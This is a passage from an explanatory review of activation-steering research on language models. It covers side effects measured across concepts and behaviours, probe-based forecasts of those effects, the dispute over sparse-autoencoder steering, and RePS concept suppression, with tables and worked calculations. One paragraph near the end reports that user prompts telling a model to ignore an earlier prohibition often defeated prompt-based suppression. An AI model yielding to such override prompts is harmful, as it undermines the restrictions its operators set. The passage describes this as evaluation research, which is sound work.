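| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The gain in the concept rating changed by less than 0.1 for all five methods, but the side effects often doubled. Of the 13 methods in the full comparison, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. Testing on only one kind of text can therefore make an edit look more selective than it is.

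The task itself causes some loss of relevance, because the prompts ask the model to mention the concept even if it has nothing to do with the question, and the training examples for the other methods do the same. Comparing this loss across methods is still useful, since they all have the same task.

### Why weak steering sometimes improves other scores

At low strengths, some methods improved off-target scores compared with the unsteered model. To find out why, Yang and colleagues reversed the directions and repeated the MMLU test on the smaller model. Some of the gains disappeared or turned into losses.

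This test can help distinguish entanglement from general degradation. For a small strength α, we can approximate an off-target score as

s(α) ≈ s(0) + bα − cα².

Reversing the direction changes the sign of the term bα, as we would expect if the two concepts are entangled. The term cα² lowers the score in both directions, as general damage does. Suppose MMLU accuracy is 56% without steering, 57% with a direction added and 53% with it subtracted. The effect of entanglement is half the difference between the two steered scores, or 2 points. The general damage is 1 point, because the average of the steered scores is 55%, 1 point below the unsteered score. Adding the direction improves accuracy because the 2 points gained from entanglement exceed the 1 point lost to general damage.

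The composite score can't make this distinction because it averages over all the concepts. If steering with half of them raises MMLU accuracy by 4 points and steering with the other half lowers it by 4, the average change is zero. General damage doesn't cancel in this way, so a high composite score is stronger evidence that steering degrades the model than a low score is that steering is selective.

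Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to an interaction between the added concept and the ability that MMLU tests. But if the MMLU results are also averages over many concepts, interactions specific to each concept should largely cancel out. The directions may instead share a component that affects MMLU performance, perhaps because their training examples have something in common besides the concept. Separate results for each concept would help distinguish between these explanations.

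### Cross-effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (7 billion). The behaviours include conciseness, empathy, giving examples and admitting uncertainty.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference in means and added it to the embeddings at five strengths, from negative to positive. They generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. Another language model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's ratings for each prompt, averaged the slopes over the prompts, and multiplied that average by the difference between the highest and lowest strengths.

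Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average ratings for empathy are 1.8, 2.1, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.4. The slope is 0.16, so the change over the whole range is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. If the ratings were 1.8, 2.1, 2.2, 2.1 and 1.8, the slope would be zero, even though empathy fell at both ends. In the formula above, the slope measures b and is unaffected by c. The researchers also excluded strengths that made the text repetitive or raised its perplexity by more than 20%. Their numbers therefore mostly reflect effects that depend on the direction, while the composite score of Yang and colleagues mostly reflects general damage.

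Only 47 to 52 of the 67 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. Each of these also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, and the typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. The largest effect in the smallest model came from steering towards clear explanations of policies, which raised the model's initiative by 1.09 points.

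About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which some directions made the answers more elaborate, with more examples and initiative, and others made them terser. But length alone explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects. Roughly half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the overall pattern. The side effects also did not arise mainly between behaviours that exclude each other by definition, because such pairs were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs.

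The effects were often asymmetric. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When steering each of two behaviours significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. The cosine between the two steering directions can't predict both effects correctly in these cases, because it is the same whichever behaviour we steer. Even the best version of the cosine explained at most 23% of the variation in effects on new behaviours.

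These ratings may not match what people would perceive. A second language model's ratings largely agreed with the first's. But when one of the researchers rated 15 of the behaviours, the rank correlation with the model's ratings reached the planned threshold of 0.70 for only four.

### Predicting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues predict the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j using only ordinary, unsteered text:

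1. They collect 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model and record the embeddings at the layer they plan to edit and at a later layer.
2. They train a linear probe at the later layer to predict the rating for behaviour j. Its weights are rⱼ.
3. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later embedding from the earlier one.
4. They multiply W by the steering direction vᵢ, which estimates how the edit will arrive at the later layer, and compute (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ.

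Steering is predicted to strengthen behaviour j if the result is positive and weaken it if the result is negative. Sorting the results by size predicts which behaviours will change most.

Suppose vᵢ = (1, 0) and rⱼ = (0.6, −0.5). Their dot product is 0.6, which suggests that behaviour j will become stronger. If the intermediate layers turn the edit into Wvᵢ = (0.5, 0.8), the prediction is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the behaviour should become weaker. Swapping i and j involves a different direction and a different probe, so the predicted effect of i on j can have the opposite sign to that of j on i.

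To test the forecast, the researchers treated each steered behaviour as new and compared the predicted order of its side effects with the measured one. The table gives the average rank correlation for behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably:

| Prediction | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
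| Probe with W | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Probe with the real shift after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar measured direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The last three rows require steering experiments. Using the real shift instead of W hardly helps, so most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation rose to 0.65–0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text is evidently less accurate on steered embeddings.

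The forecast is more useful for predicting the sign of a side effect. Among the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68, 78 and 71% of the time in the three models, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the cosine did almost as well, at 66, 75 and 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant on comparable cases. The forecast's main practical advantage over the cosine is that it also works for behaviours that have no reliable steering direction.

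For the size of the effect, the average size of the changes that other directions have caused in the same behaviour is a better guide. When Ong and colleagues used this average to pick the five behaviours most at risk, 42 to 54% of their picks were among the largest tenth of measured effects, compared with 25 to 34% when they used the forecast. The average requires steering data for other behaviours, so someone without any would have to use the forecast for both size and sign.

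### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench found in January 2025 that SAE features steered worse than simple baselines, including prompting. A reply from May 2026, *Steering LLMs?*, argues that better features and strengths can close much of the gap. The two studies differ in these ways:

| Choice | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for features | Written by a language model | Tags that people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites |
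| Selection of features | From a list of 500 concepts | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag on each site |
| Strength | One value for all features, according to the reply | Chosen separately for each feature from 20 values |
| Score | Harmonic mean of concept, relevance and fluency | The same |

The reply matches features with tags by measuring how often each feature is active in a post and checking whether this predicts the post's tags. It then discards rare tags, as well as features with little direct effect on the output.

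With these changes, SAE features in Gemma 2 9B scored about as well as LoRA on several sites but still worse than prompting. The claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines therefore doesn't apply to prompting, the strongest baseline. The comparison with LoRA is also uncertain, because the LoRA score came from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so LoRA might have too.

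Easier labels don't explain the whole improvement, because the selected features still steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original labels from the language model. But the method didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B, so its success may depend on the model or its SAE.

Yang and colleagues included two SAE methods in their October 2026 comparison. In the English test on Gemma 2 2B, both raised the AxBench score by less than 0.1. This is consistent with the original result but doesn't refute the reply, because they used AxBench's type of concept list and one steering strength per method.

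In one of the reply's examples, a model with a strengthened feature for alcohol correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised drinking responsibly. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. In another example, with a feature for China strengthened, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. Its relevance rating was 0, which made the total score 0. The scores reflect problems in these answers, but they would not change if the model had also become worse at mathematics.

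The ratings can be wrong. When a feature for Spain made the model write a comment in Spanish inside code, the rating for the concept was 0. In AxBench's check on 30 answers, the ratings from the language model had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, about the same as the correlation of 0.57 between different people's ratings. Individual ratings are therefore noisy, but averages over thousands of answers are more reliable.

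### Choosing features with fewer side effects

If some SAE features have fewer side effects than others, it would help to identify them in advance. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested this on 300 features in each of four models. He added each feature's direction to the last token of various texts and measured two things:

- Stability is how consistently the edit changes the output scores in the same direction across texts. For each text, Duan takes the cosine between the change in the scores and the average change, then averages the absolute values.
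- Collateral is the number of features at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the overall size of the change in the output.

He then predicted these measures from properties that require no steering, such as how similar a feature's direction is to those of other features, which other features are active with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output scores. To test the predictions, he compared the features with the best and worst predicted results on new texts:

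| Model | Stability, best / worst | Collateral, best / worst |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21 / 0.28 |

Only GPT-2 small improved on both measures, and its collateral result was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The property that best predicted collateral also differed between models. In GPT-2 small it was similarity to other directions, as the overlap formula would suggest, while in Llama it was the direct effect on the output scores. A user would therefore have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE.

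Collateral counts every feature that changes, including those that represent the target concept. If strengthening a feature for dogs activates later features for dogs, the score gets worse even though the edit worked as intended. A low score may therefore indicate a narrow effect, not necessarily a selective one. Duan also used a strength of 1 in the main comparison, whereas *Steering LLMs?* set features to values between 100 and 575 in Gemma 2 9B. Side effects could be quite different at such strengths.

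### Removing a concept instead of adding it

Most of these comparisons test how well a method adds a concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also trains directions for suppression. Its method, RePS (Reference-free Preference Steering), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without it. Training adjusts a direction w so that adding it makes the answer with the concept more probable and removing it makes the other answer more probable.

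To remove the concept, RePS uses a one-sided projection:

h′ = h − [ReLU(h·w)/|w|²]w.

If w = (2, 0), the embedding (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−3, 1) stays the same. The method therefore leaves opposite concepts unchanged, as with the colours in the previous section.

The training objective for removal is to increase

Δ = (β/|y|) log p(y) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ),

where y is the answer without the concept and yᶜ the one with it. |y| and |yᶜ| are their lengths in tokens, and p is the probability that the model gives an answer after the edit. The weight β is 1 unless the unedited model strongly prefers the answer with the concept. If both answers have 20 tokens and their log probabilities are −20 and −24, Δ is −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. Lowering the second log probability to −60 raises Δ to 2, and the training loss, −log σ(Δ), falls from 0.60 to 0.13. (σ is the logistic function, which turns any number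 into a value between 0 and 1.)

Wu and colleagues compared RePS with ordinary training, which only makes the model more likely to produce answers with the concept. Directions from the two methods suppressed concepts about equally well in two Gemma 2 models, but those from RePS did better in the Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters. RePS added concepts better than earlier steering methods did, but not as well as prompting.

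Steering has an advantage over prompting in suppressing a concept. If one prompt forbids the concept, a user can write another that gets the model to ignore the first. In tests by Wu and colleagues, such attacks often defeated prompting, but steering with RePS withstood them, as expected, because the edit applies to the embedding whatever the user writes.

Resistance to attack doesn't show that the suppression was selective, because a wrecking-ball intervention would also stop the model from mentioning the concept, whatever the prompt. When Yang and colleagues used RePS to add concepts to the smaller Gemma 2 model, it had almost the same effect on the target as prompting (0.92 points compared with 0.96). But relevance fell by 0.48 points with RePS and 0.11 with prompting, and fluency fell by 0.17 and 0.01. Suppression may not cause the same losses, because it uses the one-sided projection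 instead of adding a vector. A fair comparison would suppress the same concept equally well with RePS and with a prompt, then measure the eleven side effects on questions unrelated to the concept.
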